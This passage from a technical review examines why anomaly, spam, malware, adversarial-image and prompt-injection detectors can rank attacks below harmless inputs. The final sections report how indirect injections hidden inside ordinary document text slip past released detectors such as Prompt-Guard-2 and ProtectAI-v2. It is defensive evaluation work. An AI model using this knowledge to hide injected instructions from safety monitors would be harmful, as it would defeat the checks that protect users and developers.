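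Serrà and colleagues describe the difference as one of complexity. They took images of random noise and averaged them over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single flat colour, and the likelihood rose at every step. They also compressed ordinary images with standard lossless software, and the images that compressed best had the highest likelihoods. Using the compressed size alone as the score gave an AUROC of 0.077 on house numbers, almost the same as the 0.083 from the trained model.

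Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general account. If images come from a distribution *Q* and the model's distribution is *P*, then

average log-likelihood = −KL(*Q*‖*P*) − H(*Q*)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits the images, and is what a detector of unfamiliar images should respond to. The second, the entropy of the images, measures how varied they are and does not depend on the model. In the bell-curve example with a variance of 0.95, the poor fit lowers the unfamiliar images' log-likelihood by about 2 units, but their lower entropy raises it by about 79.

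### What real models add

The bell-curve example is incomplete because its familiar and unfamiliar images come from overlapping distributions, whereas no photograph of a frog is also a photograph of a house number. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that if the two kinds of image don't overlap at all, a perfect model would give the unfamiliar ones a likelihood of zero. Real models give them a higher likelihood than that, so they must also fit their training data imperfectly.

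*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) helps explain where the unwanted likelihood comes from by comparing two models. The full model predicts each pixel from all the earlier pixels in the image, while the local model uses only those at most three rows or columns away. The local model can therefore learn about edges and smooth patches but not about animals. On house numbers, both models scored 2.13 bits per dimension. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the full model scored 3.12 and the local model 3.25. Learning about larger structures thus improved the full model's score on the photographs by only 0.13 bits, while the house numbers scored about a full bit better than the photographs. The likelihood mostly measures how easy it is to predict a pixel from its neighbours, and that is easier in house numbers.

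The choice of prior, the simple distribution that the points should follow when models like Glow convert images into points, also matters. It is usually a single bell curve. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that if the training images fall into separate clusters, such as trousers and trainers, stretching one bell curve over both leaves high density in the gap between them. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, points in the gap had an average log-likelihood of −4.87 with a one-peaked prior, not far below the −3.25 of the real data. With a two-peaked prior, the average for points in the gap fell to −40.11.

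The same change made handwritten digits much less likely under models trained on images of trousers and trainers. But fitting a single peak to two clusters can't be the whole explanation, because digits still got a high likelihood when Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a single-peaked model on trousers alone or trainers alone.

### Treating a very high likelihood as suspicious

In the bell-curve example, familiar images lie in a thin shell, and their likelihoods fall in a narrow range. Information theorists call the set of such images the typical set. An image near the centre has too high a likelihood to belong to it. A detector could therefore raise an alarm when a likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test.

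The typicality test works on a batch of *M* images. It first averages their negative log-likelihoods, then measures how far this average is from the average for the training set:

distance = | (1/*M*) Σ −log *p*(*x*ₘ) − training average |

To set the threshold, the researchers repeatedly drew batches of the same size from familiar images held out of training, and chose a distance that 99% of these batches stayed below.

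With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while falsely flagging about 1% of familiar batches. A recall of 42% at that false positive rate is far better than chance, but Serrà and colleagues later printed it as 0.42 in a table of AUROCs, where it looks like a mild inversion.

Batches help because averaging likelihoods over *M* images divides their spread by √*M* and leaves the gap between the two kinds of image unchanged. But this requires every image in the batch to be of the same kind, so a monitor looking for one dangerous input among thousands of ordinary ones has to judge each input alone.

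Serrà and colleagues tried a two-sided score on single images, using the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average for familiar images. They compared it with their own score, which is the negative log-likelihood minus the image's compressed size, so that simple images no longer have an advantage. The table gives both scores' AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Low likelihood | Unusual likelihood, high or low | Corrected for compressed size |
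|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.001 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Other photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | 0.646 | 0.472 | 0.859 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two-sided score corrects the inversion on house numbers about as well as theory predicts. In the bell-curve example, the same change raises the AUROC from 0.08 to about 0.85. But it lowers the AUROC for both sets of faces to slightly below chance. The likelihoods of the faces tend to be closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of CIFAR-10's own photographs, so the two-sided score rates the faces as more typical than those photographs.

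Nalisnick and colleagues found similar failures with the batch test. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, a large batch of CIFAR photographs was closer to the training average than new celebrity faces were, so any threshold that caught the photographs would also have flagged the faces. With another model, trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1% of 25-image batches of letters. If two kinds of image have the same range of likelihoods, no test based on likelihood alone can tell them apart.

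### Repairs that cause new inversions

Several methods divide the likelihood by that of a second, more general model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that this helps because the entropy of the incoming images appears in both average log-likelihoods and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The compression score in the table works the same way, with the compression software as the general model.

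However, a correction for simple images can make detection worse when the unfamiliar images are more complex than the training images. Kamkari and colleagues tested the corrections on models trained on house numbers, a case that earlier comparisons had often left out because it was too easy. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.987 on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the compression score lowered this to 0.771. A likelihood ratio inverted the detector, lowering the AUROC to 0.302 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.996 to 0.099 on faces.

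Their own method keeps the likelihood and adds a second measurement, the local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways an image can change while the model still assigns it a high likelihood. They argue that simple images lie on ridges of high density that are so thin they contain almost no probability, which would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers. The detector therefore raises an alarm if either the likelihood or the dimension is low. With a flow model (the same type as Glow) trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.936 on house numbers and 0.655 on faces, and its score in the reverse case stayed at 0.987. These figures are somewhat generous, because the calculation uses the results to pick the best pair of thresholds for each false positive rate.

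*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a related failure in a much larger diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. The model could often accurately reconstruct pictures of textures from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, corrects the inverted order by adding more noise to an image the less it resembles a stored bank of familiar ones. The correction still works if the model receives only the noise and not the image, which suggests that detection depends mostly on the comparison with the stored images and little on the model's likelihood.

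### Detecting AI-generated images

New image generators appear constantly, so a detector of AI-generated images that doesn't need examples from each one is attractive. *RIGID* (He, Chen and Ho, 2024) describes one based on sensitivity to noise. The detector adds a little random noise to an image and runs both versions through DINOv2, a network that converts images into lists of features. It then measures the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. He and colleagues observed that noise changes the features of generated images more than those of real photographs, so RIGID flags images with a low similarity. Its AUROC averaged 0.867 over nine generators on one test set and 0.877 over seven on another.

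In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested whether real photographs are always more stable than generated images. They built their own version of the RIGID score and tested it on 800 real photographs and 700 generated images, 100 from each of seven generators. At a noise level of 0.05, about 13 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the AUROC was 0.93 on images from BigGAN and 0.41 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They repeated the test at other noise levels.

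| Generator | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.851 | 0.446 |
| GLIDE | 0.973 | 0.823 | 0.689 | 0.394 |
| ADM | 0.848 | 0.815 | 0.764 | 0.553 |
| VQDM | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.790 | 0.474 |
| Midjourney | 0.787 | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.341 |
| Wukong | 0.598 | 0.444 | 0.371 | 0.169 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.534 | 0.405 | 0.336 | 0.149 |

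All seven AUROCs are above 0.5 at the lowest noise level, and six are below 0.5 at the highest. The columns use the same images and differ only in the noise level, which a developer might choose once and never revisit.

Each AUROC comes from only 100 generated and 800 real images, so its standard error would be about 0.03 if the score carried no information. The 0.405 for Stable Diffusion at the second noise level is about three standard errors below 0.5, so it is probably a real inversion, but the 0.444 for Wukong could be chance. At the highest noise level, the detector is clearly inverted on four generators and close to chance on the other three. Reducing the noise to the lowest level removed the inversion for Stable Diffusion, but the AUROC of 0.534 is so close to chance that the detector could barely tell that generator's images from real ones.

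The reversal is visible in the raw similarities. At a noise level of 0.01, real photographs averaged 0.9952 and Stable Diffusion images 0.9948, a tiny gap in the expected direction. At 0.05, the order had switched, with photographs at 0.9465 and Stable Diffusion images at 0.9568. At 0.30, photographs averaged 0.389 and Stable Diffusion images 0.650. Zhou and Wang suggest, but haven't tested, that Stable Diffusion images are locally smooth, so their features survive strong noise better than those of a detailed photograph.

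### Ruling out a mistake

An AUROC below 0.5 could also come from a programming error, such as a flipped sign or swapped labels. Zhou and Wang had several reasons to reject this. The same formula scored every image, so a flipped sign would have reversed the results for all seven generators, not just two. The reversal was already visible in the average similarities, before anyone calculated an AUROC. These averages correctly predicted which side of 0.5 the AUROC would fall on in all 21 cases they checked. A second run with separate code and new noise gave almost the same scores, with a correlation of 0.989. Another program, which counted wins pair by pair, reproduced every AUROC.

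File format was another possible cause. The real photographs in the collection were JPEG files and the generated images were PNG files, so a detector might have been responding to traces of compression. Zhou and Wang resaved every image as a high-quality JPEG and repeated the test. The AUROC for Stable Diffusion was 0.400, almost unchanged.

Other researchers have had better results with the same idea. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, tested RIGID on images from the same larger collection and got 0.650 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.639 for Wukong. These were among RIGID's weakest results, but they were not inverted. *RA-Det* (2026) presents another detector based on sensitivity to small changes and reports that the difference between real and generated images holds for multiple generators and survives image distortions.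 The inversion therefore occurs with certain generators at certain settings, not in every detector that uses the idea. The audit also covers only older generators, so it doesn't show how the score would rank images from the latest ones.

### Why averaging two detectors did not help

Zhou and Wang also tested a score that measures how much an image changes when Stable Diffusion's image encoder and decoder compress and reconstruct it. Generated images should change less than real ones. On the re-saved images, the best version of this score had an overall AUROC of 0.835. It did well where the noise score was inverted, with 0.798 on Stable Diffusion and 0.816 on Wukong. The noise score did better on VQDM, with 0.834 against 0.690.

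Zhou and Wang combined two detectors with different weaknesses by putting their scores on a common scale and averaging them, but the result, 0.829, was no better than the reconstruction score alone. Averaging all four scores in the study, including one close to chance, gave 0.782. On Stable Diffusion images, the noise score pulls the average in the wrong direction and cancels some of what the reconstruction score gets right, whereas a score at chance would only add random error. Reversing the noise score for these images would require knowing which generator each image came from.

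### Testing the direction

Developers can set up both kinds of detector using normal data alone, which makes these detectors attractive. He and colleagues, for instance, suggest a threshold that lets through about 95% of real photographs. This fixes the false positive rate but doesn't show whether generated images will fall above or below the threshold. Developers who have only normal data therefore can't tell whether their detector is inverted.

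The direction of such a score needs to be checked for each kind of input and each setting, using labelled examples of that kind. Even a modest number of examples can help. Huang and colleagues kept RIGID's assumption that real images are more stable, but replaced the noise with blur and used labelled real and generated images to choose which layer of a network to measure. Their AUROC for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.929, compared with RIGID's 0.650. On a second collection, with images from 4,803 generators, the same layer gave 0.891, compared with RIGID's 0.638.

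## What did spam filters and malware detectors show about adversaries?

Unlike photographs of house numbers, spam is designed to fool a detector. Spammers can lower a message's score until it just passes the filter, which defeats the threshold but leaves most of the ranking intact. They can also keep lowering the score until the message looks more innocent than ordinary email, which inverts the ranking.

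### How innocent words change a spam score

A naive Bayes filter learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate email. It scores a message by adding up one weight per word:

score = log [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ] + Σ log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. With logarithms to base 2, a word eight times as common in spam as in legitimate email adds 3 to the score, and a word four times as common in legitimate email subtracts 2. The method is "naive" because it treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. An innocent word therefore lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the message contains. (Some later classifiers avoid this by never letting an added feature lower the score.)

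Suppose spam and legitimate email are equally common, so the first term is zero, and the filter blocks any message that scores above 0. Suppose also that the scores of legitimate emails follow a bell curve with an average of −6 and a standard deviation of 4, so the filter wrongly blocks about 7% of them. A spam message containing "prescription" (+4), "discount" (+3) and "click" (+2) scores 9, giving odds of 512 to 1 that it is spam. The spammer then adds words from ordinary office email, each with a weight of −2.

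| Innocent words added | Score | Blocked? | Legitimate emails that score lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | Yes | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | −1 | No | 89% |
| 8 | −7 | No | 40% |
| 12 | −15 | No | 1% |

The filter's AUROC is the average of the last column over all spam messages. If every spam message scored the same as this one, the AUROC would be 0.89 with five added words (a threshold failure) and 0.01 with twelve (an inversion). The filter would catch no spam in either case.

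Spam with just enough innocent words to land exactly at the threshold still scores higher than every legitimate email the filter lets through, so the AUROC for such messages is one minus the false positive rate, or 0.93 here. To make the filter do worse than chance, spammers have to add far more innocent words than they need to get through, enough to outweigh all the real signs of spam, as the reversed shortcut did in the two-cue example.

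### When does it pay to overshoot?

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which each side has gains and losses. In its main experiments, the spammer knows the filter's weights exactly, gains 20 points for every spam message that gets through, and loses one point for each word added. The spammer's best strategy is to add the fewest words that will take a message across the filter's threshold, and to leave the message alone if that would take more than 20 words. Extra words lose points and gain nothing, so this spammer never deliberately goes further past the threshold than necessary.

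Dalvi and colleagues tested a naive Bayes filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 once the spammer had added words. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

They then built a filter that expects the spammer's move. For each incoming message *x′*, it estimates how likely a spammer is to send it:

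P(*x′* | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam), summed over every original message *x* that the spammer would turn into *x′*

The new filter missed 93 spam messages when the spammer added words, about as many as the old filter had missed before the attack. It blocked no legitimate messages, whereas the old filter had blocked two. Spammers in this game rarely send a suspicious message without changing it, so a message that still looks suspicious is more likely to be legitimate.

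This result depends on the filter knowing the spammer's costs and method. The new filter also gives the spammer a reason to add more innocent words than necessary. A message with several extra words is not the lowest-cost disguise of any spam message, so under the formula above the new filter would judge it much as the old one did. Dalvi and colleagues did not test a spammer who does this.

The spammer and the filter took turns adapting for several rounds. Once the spammer had used certain innocent words, those words became common in spam and stopped lowering a message's spam score. The spammer then switched to other words, and the original ones became useful again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

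### How many words did it take?

Real spammers usually don't know a filter's weights. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how well spammers could do without them. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set each threshold to block 10% of legitimate email. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy filter. Both add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights to separate spam from legitimate email as well as possible. The table shows how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

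| Words the spammer adds | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Backfires | Backfires |
| The most common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words common in English but rare in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| Words chosen with a few thousand test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Words chosen with over 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words made messages look more like spam because so many spammers were already doing it. Sending test messages helped spammers because it showed them which words the filter treated as innocent.

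On unaltered email, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to fool once the spammer could test it. It relied more heavily on a few words. Adding the one word that counted most toward a message being legitimate moved a typical blocked spam message 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

Lowd and Meek also simulated attacks in which the spammer added words one at a time until the message passed. Naive Bayes then blocked 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the word list, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After Lowd and Meek added altered spam to the training data and retrained both filters, they blocked about as much spam as before the attack, at worst 0.15% less.

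That test used the same word lists before and after retraining, so it measured how well the filters handled an attack they had already seen. Lowd and Meek assumed that a company could retrain its filter faster than spammers could find new words. Retraining on such spam can also do harm. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which spam containing common words made a filter more suspicious of email in general. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

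Neither Dalvi and colleagues nor Lowd and Meek report an AUROC for the altered spam. Their simulated spammers stopped altering a message once it passed the filter, so most altered messages probably still scored higher than most legitimate email. These failures are therefore evidence of lost recall, not of inversion. A spammer who can't see the threshold, or who sends one message to people with many different filters, has more reason to add extra words to be safe, but neither study measured how many such a spammer would add.

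### Malware and "ROC inversion"

Malware authors have more room to overshoot than spammers do. A program file can contain a lot of data that never runs, so its author can change the file a great deal without changing what the program does.

Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, tested this on a neural network that detects malware from a file's raw bytes. They trained it on half a million programs and tested it on 2,000 clean and 2,000 malicious files from the month after training. They used a weak version, which misclassified 855 of the 4,000 files, so that changes in its ROC curve would be easy to see.

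They then added extra bytes to copies of these files until the network confidently gave the wrong answer, with an output above 0.97. This produced 524 malicious files that the network classified as clean and 512 clean files that it classified as malicious. With these added to the test set, the ROC curve for the whole mixture fell to around the chance line. The altered malicious files probably scored below most of the clean ones, but the paper gives no AUROC for them alone. Part of the drop came from the altered clean files, which a malware author has less reason to produce.

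The same paper introduced the term "ROC inversion", but used it for something else. Suppose a company adds a second detector for adversarial inputs, and reverses the main detector's verdict whenever the second one raises an alarm. Echauz and colleagues showed that this makes the system worse in normal conditions.

The mathematical model assumes that clean and malicious inputs are equally common, that scores are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and that the main detector already makes the best possible use of the score. Under these assumptions, the main detector is right 93% of the time. Its mistakes cluster at scores near zero, so a second detector trained on an equal mix of mistakes and correct verdicts flags every score between about −2.6 and 2.6. In normal traffic, 26% of inputs fall in that range, and the main detector is right on about 76% of them. Reversing its verdicts on those inputs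 lowers that figure to about 24% and overall accuracy to 79%.

Despite the name, this leaves the whole system above chance. The model's formulas give an AUROC of 0.98 for the main detector and 0.94 for the combination. Only the inputs between −2.6 and 2.6 are ranked in reverse order, which gives them an AUROC of 0.17 instead of 0.83.

For an attack campaign, Echauz and colleagues predicted a different effect, which they called a "pinch-down". They assumed that the main detector misclassifies half of all inputs during the campaign, and that these inputs resemble its natural mistakes. Accuracy at the usual threshold is then 50%, and the ROC curve touches the chance line at that point. But the mistakes still score close to the threshold, so the formulas give an AUROC of about 0.70. In the malware test, the researchers chose files that the network misclassified with high confidence, and the whole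 curve dropped. The ranking depends more on how far an attack moves scores past the threshold than on whether the attack succeeds.

### Detectors of adversarial images

An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often too small to notice, that make a classifier give it the wrong label. Many researchers have tried to build detectors that flag such images. An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool both it and the classifier.

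Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They began with a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detectors. One detector that had caught 99% of simpler attacks caught 81% of these, and only by also flagging 28% of unaltered images. Another worked on handwritten digits because the borders of those images are almost always black, and typical attacks leave faint marks there. An attacker could remove this shortcut cue by leaving the border alone, and the detector did not work on colour photographs.

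Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for each of the ten detectors, and every detector failed. The most resistant one ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images if the answers varied. On colour photographs, it had caught 95% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The attack designed to evade it succeeded 98% of the time. This attack had to change the images about five times as much as an attack on an unprotected classifier, but people still couldn't see the changes.

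These results show that recall collapsed, but they don't show inversion, because Carlini and Wagner reported success rates and how much they changed the images, not AUROCs. One detector they attacked flags images whose internal features are unlike those of the training images. Their attack stopped lowering an image's score once the image looked more typical than half of the training set, so the detector would have an AUROC near 0.5 against this attack.

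They did find one unintended reversal. When they altered colour photographs using the attack that doesn't take the detector into account, the same detector rated the altered image as more typical than the original 80% of the time. That figure compares each image only with its own original, so the detector's AUROC could have been closer to chance.

### Measured overshooting

Carlini later studied a single defence, the "honeypot", and measured the difference between reaching the threshold and going past it. The defence's designers had planted a weakness in a classifier so that attacks would tend to exploit it. Their detector then flagged any image whose activations resembled those the weakness produces. They reported an AUROC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks.

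Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, first used an attack that balanced fooling the classifier with lowering the detector's score. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.46, close to chance. Carlini then changed the attack so that, whenever an image already fooled the classifier, all further changes went into lowering the detector's score. The AUROC fell to 0.02, even though the limit on how much the image could change was the same.

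The designers responded by adding randomness and using more layers of the network. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked a version with added randomness and three other published detectors. The table shows how often the better of their attacks produced the wrong label they had chosen and avoided detection. The smaller limit on changes is about 3 brightness steps out of 255, and the larger is about 8.

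| Detector | 5% false positives, larger limit | 50% false positives, smaller limit | 50% false positives, larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 100% | 93% | 92% |
| Dense-layer analysis | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | 100% | 77% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 100% | 54% | 62% |

The columns with a 50% false positive rate show how the detectors rank attacks against harmless images. At that rate, an attack evades detection only if it scores lower than the median harmless image. A detector that guessed at random would miss about half of the attacks, so success rates far above 50% show that most attacks score as less suspicious than most harmless images. For two of the detectors, attacks scored this low much more often when the attacker could change the image more.

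The steganalysis detector, which looks for disturbed patterns among neighbouring pixels, instead had an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 with the smaller limit. Bryniarski and colleagues found it hard to push an image's score below that of the original. If attacked images score about the same as their originals, the detector performs at about chance rather than below it.

Attackers in these experiments face no penalty for extra changes within the limit, whereas the spammer is penalized for every word. An AUROC of 0.02 therefore shows how far a determined attacker can push a score, but not where attackers facing other penalties would stop.

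### Where these detectors stand in 2026

Detectors of adversarial images now do well against many attacks that weren't designed to evade them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.98 on four such attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained on one type of attack that still ranked four other types well. An unfamiliar attack alone therefore doesn't make these detectors score worse than chance.

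Attacks on the detector's own score still do so very reliably. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four standard detectors on three image collections. Each test used 1,000 successful attacks and was repeated with three random seeds. They also tested their own detector, a second network called a verifier.

| Score under attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
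| Classifier's confidence in its answer | 0.027 | 0.091 | 0.016 |
| Energy (uses all the classifier's outputs) | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.012 |
| Distance from typical features | 0.006 | 0.162 | 0.118 |
| Small classifier on activations | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.370 |
| Trained verifier | 0.791 | 0.808 | 0.799 |

All twelve AUROCs for the standard detectors are below 0.5, and most are below 0.1. Classifiers label some real photographs less confidently than others, because some are blurred or show an object from an odd angle. An attacker can adjust an image until the classifier is more confident in the wrong label than it is in the right label for most real photographs.

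The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, it learns to correctly label images that the researchers altered to fool both networks. In use, it raises an alarm if it gives a low probability to the classifier's answer. Without this training, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was about 0.01.

Even with the training, 51% to 57% of the attacks got past the verifier when its threshold flagged about 5% of harmless images. A different attack, which limits the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, got through about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The AUROCs were still better than chance, at 0.65 and 0.72, so this was a threshold failure.

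Detectors of AI-generated images are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) altered images to fool seven such detectors at once, and every other detector they tested also did worse on the altered images. The test probably overstates what a forger could achieve, because the researchers also altered real photographs to make them look generated, and a forger usually controls only the fakes.

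An attacker may not need a detector to test attacks on. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested three detectors that measure how well an image survives compression and reconstruction. The attack used only an image encoder and decoder of the kind these detectors use, and every detector received the same altered images. Changes of 3 or 4 brightness steps out of 255 generally lowered the AUROC to 0.5 or below.

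Overshooting can give an attack away if a detector also looks for inputs that seem too innocent. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a stored set of harmless ones and raises an alarm if the two differ in how varied their features are or in how those features respond to a little noise. The test caught practically all adversarial batches of ten images when the attack was limited to changes of 4 brightness steps, and it withstood an attack designed to defeat it. However, it doesn't identify which images in a batch are adversarial, and a harmless change in the incoming images can also set it off.

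## Do detectors of malicious prompts rank new attacks below harmless text?

A new attack on a language model can get past a detector just by differing from the attacks the detector was trained on, even if it wasn't designed to evade detection. Besides jailbreaks, the new attacks include two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user types instructions meant to override those of the application's developer, while in an indirect injection, an attacker hides such instructions in a document that the model reads.

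Tests published in 2026 include examples of inversion, blindness, threshold failure and success on new attacks. Inversion, in which a detector ranks attacks below harmless text, is the rarest of the four. The clearest example of inversion is one released detector tested on one type of indirect injection.

### From direct to indirect injections

Biswas tested three released detectors roughly as a company might use them: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each detector's threshold using a collection of direct injections and 399 harmless prompts. The threshold was the score that 1% of those harmless prompts exceeded, and it stayed the same for every other test. Biswas later added Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model acting as a judge.

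The indirect attacks included the 150 instructions described earlier, which Biswas calls hijacks, such as orders to answer in emoji or in code. Another 60 attacks inserted scams or misinformation. The same 778 clean documents served as the comparison for both groups. The table gives each AUROC, with the share of attacks missed in brackets.

| Detector | Direct injections | Jailbreaks | Indirect, harmful | Indirect, hijack |
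|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.882 (55%) | 0.986 (14%) | 0.444 (65%) | 0.424 (69%) |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.942 (53%) | 0.993 (1%) | 0.894 (22%) | 0.625 (69%) |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.777 (84%) | 0.955 (8%) | 0.694 (90%) | 0.585 (97%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.960 (31%) | 0.961 (8%) | 0.929 (47%) | 0.909 (80%) |

Every detector ranks jailbreaks well. On hijacks, the judge has a threshold failure, both versions of Prompt-Guard-2 perform close to chance, and ProtectAI-v2 is mildly inverted, meaning it tends to rank hijacks below harmless text. A standard approximation gives ProtectAI-v2 a 95% interval of about 0.38 to 0.47 on hijacks and 0.37 to 0.52 on harmful injections. Only the hijack interval excludes 0.5, which is chance, so only that result is likely to be a real inversion. The hijack interval is probably too narrow, because the 150 hijacks cover just five kinds of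 instruction.

Moving the threshold didn't help the three released detectors. Biswas reset each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the clean documents. ProtectAI-v2 then missed 99% of the hijacks, and the two versions of Prompt-Guard-2 missed 96% and 100%. ProtectAI-v2 gave some clean documents scores of almost 1, which left no room for a threshold above them.

The detectors scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless. This is largely because the thresholds were very low. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, which was 0.004 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2. But the average missed attack scored two to thirty times lower than the threshold, so most missed attacks scored well below it.

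The expected calibration error, a common test of whether probabilities are trustworthy, can fail to reveal this. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on harmful injections, the error was 0.062, where 0 is perfect, but that figure averages over the attacks and 13 times as many clean documents. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907.

Biswas ran the indirect injections on two small language models, and about two in five worked. The ones missed by ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 worked about as often as the ones those detectors caught.

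### Harmful wording or hidden instructions?

To find out why the detectors missed so much, Biswas separately varied whether an instruction had harmful wording and whether it appeared alone or inside a document. The table shows the average attack probability in each case.

| Detector | Hijack, alone | Hijack, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
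| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector that recognized the structure of an indirect injection would give higher scores to instructions inside documents. None of the three does so to any useful extent. Biswas concludes that they respond to harmful wording instead. This description fits the larger Prompt-Guard-2 well, because its score depends mostly on the wording and hardly at all on the document.

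ProtectAI-v2 is an exception, because it gave harmlessly worded instructions more than twice the score of harmful ones when the instructions stood alone. The surrounding document lowered its score. Biswas tested whether length alone caused this by surrounding the same instructions with 600 characters of either ordinary document text or neutral padding. The average score was 0.007 with the document text and 0.600 with the padding, so the ordinary text, rather than the added length, hid the instruction.

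This explains how ProtectAI-v2 misses hidden instructions, but not why it ranks them below clean documents. If the ordinary text hid an instruction completely, a document would score the same with or without it, and the AUROC would be about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means something makes clean documents tend to score higher than attacked ones, and the experiment didn't test what causes this. The indirect attacks also all came from one benchmark, BIPIA, so the inversion might not appear with other documents.

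### Leaving out whole datasets

Developers often test a detector by pooling many datasets, training on most of the prompts and testing on the rest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared this with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. The detectors were linear probes, and the 18 datasets held about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, both kinds of injection and harmless text. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with the usual test and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. For probes on three other models, AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

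The usual test is too easy because a probe can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. One of the harmless datasets consists of Enron company emails, so anything typical of those emails counts as evidence of safety. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

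Fomin also looked for individual shortcuts, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features that are each meant to represent one concept. If *w* is a feature's weight in a probe trained on everything, and *w*₋ᵢ is its weight when dataset *i* is left out, the feature's retention is

*r* = the smallest value of *w*₋ᵢ / *w* over all the datasets

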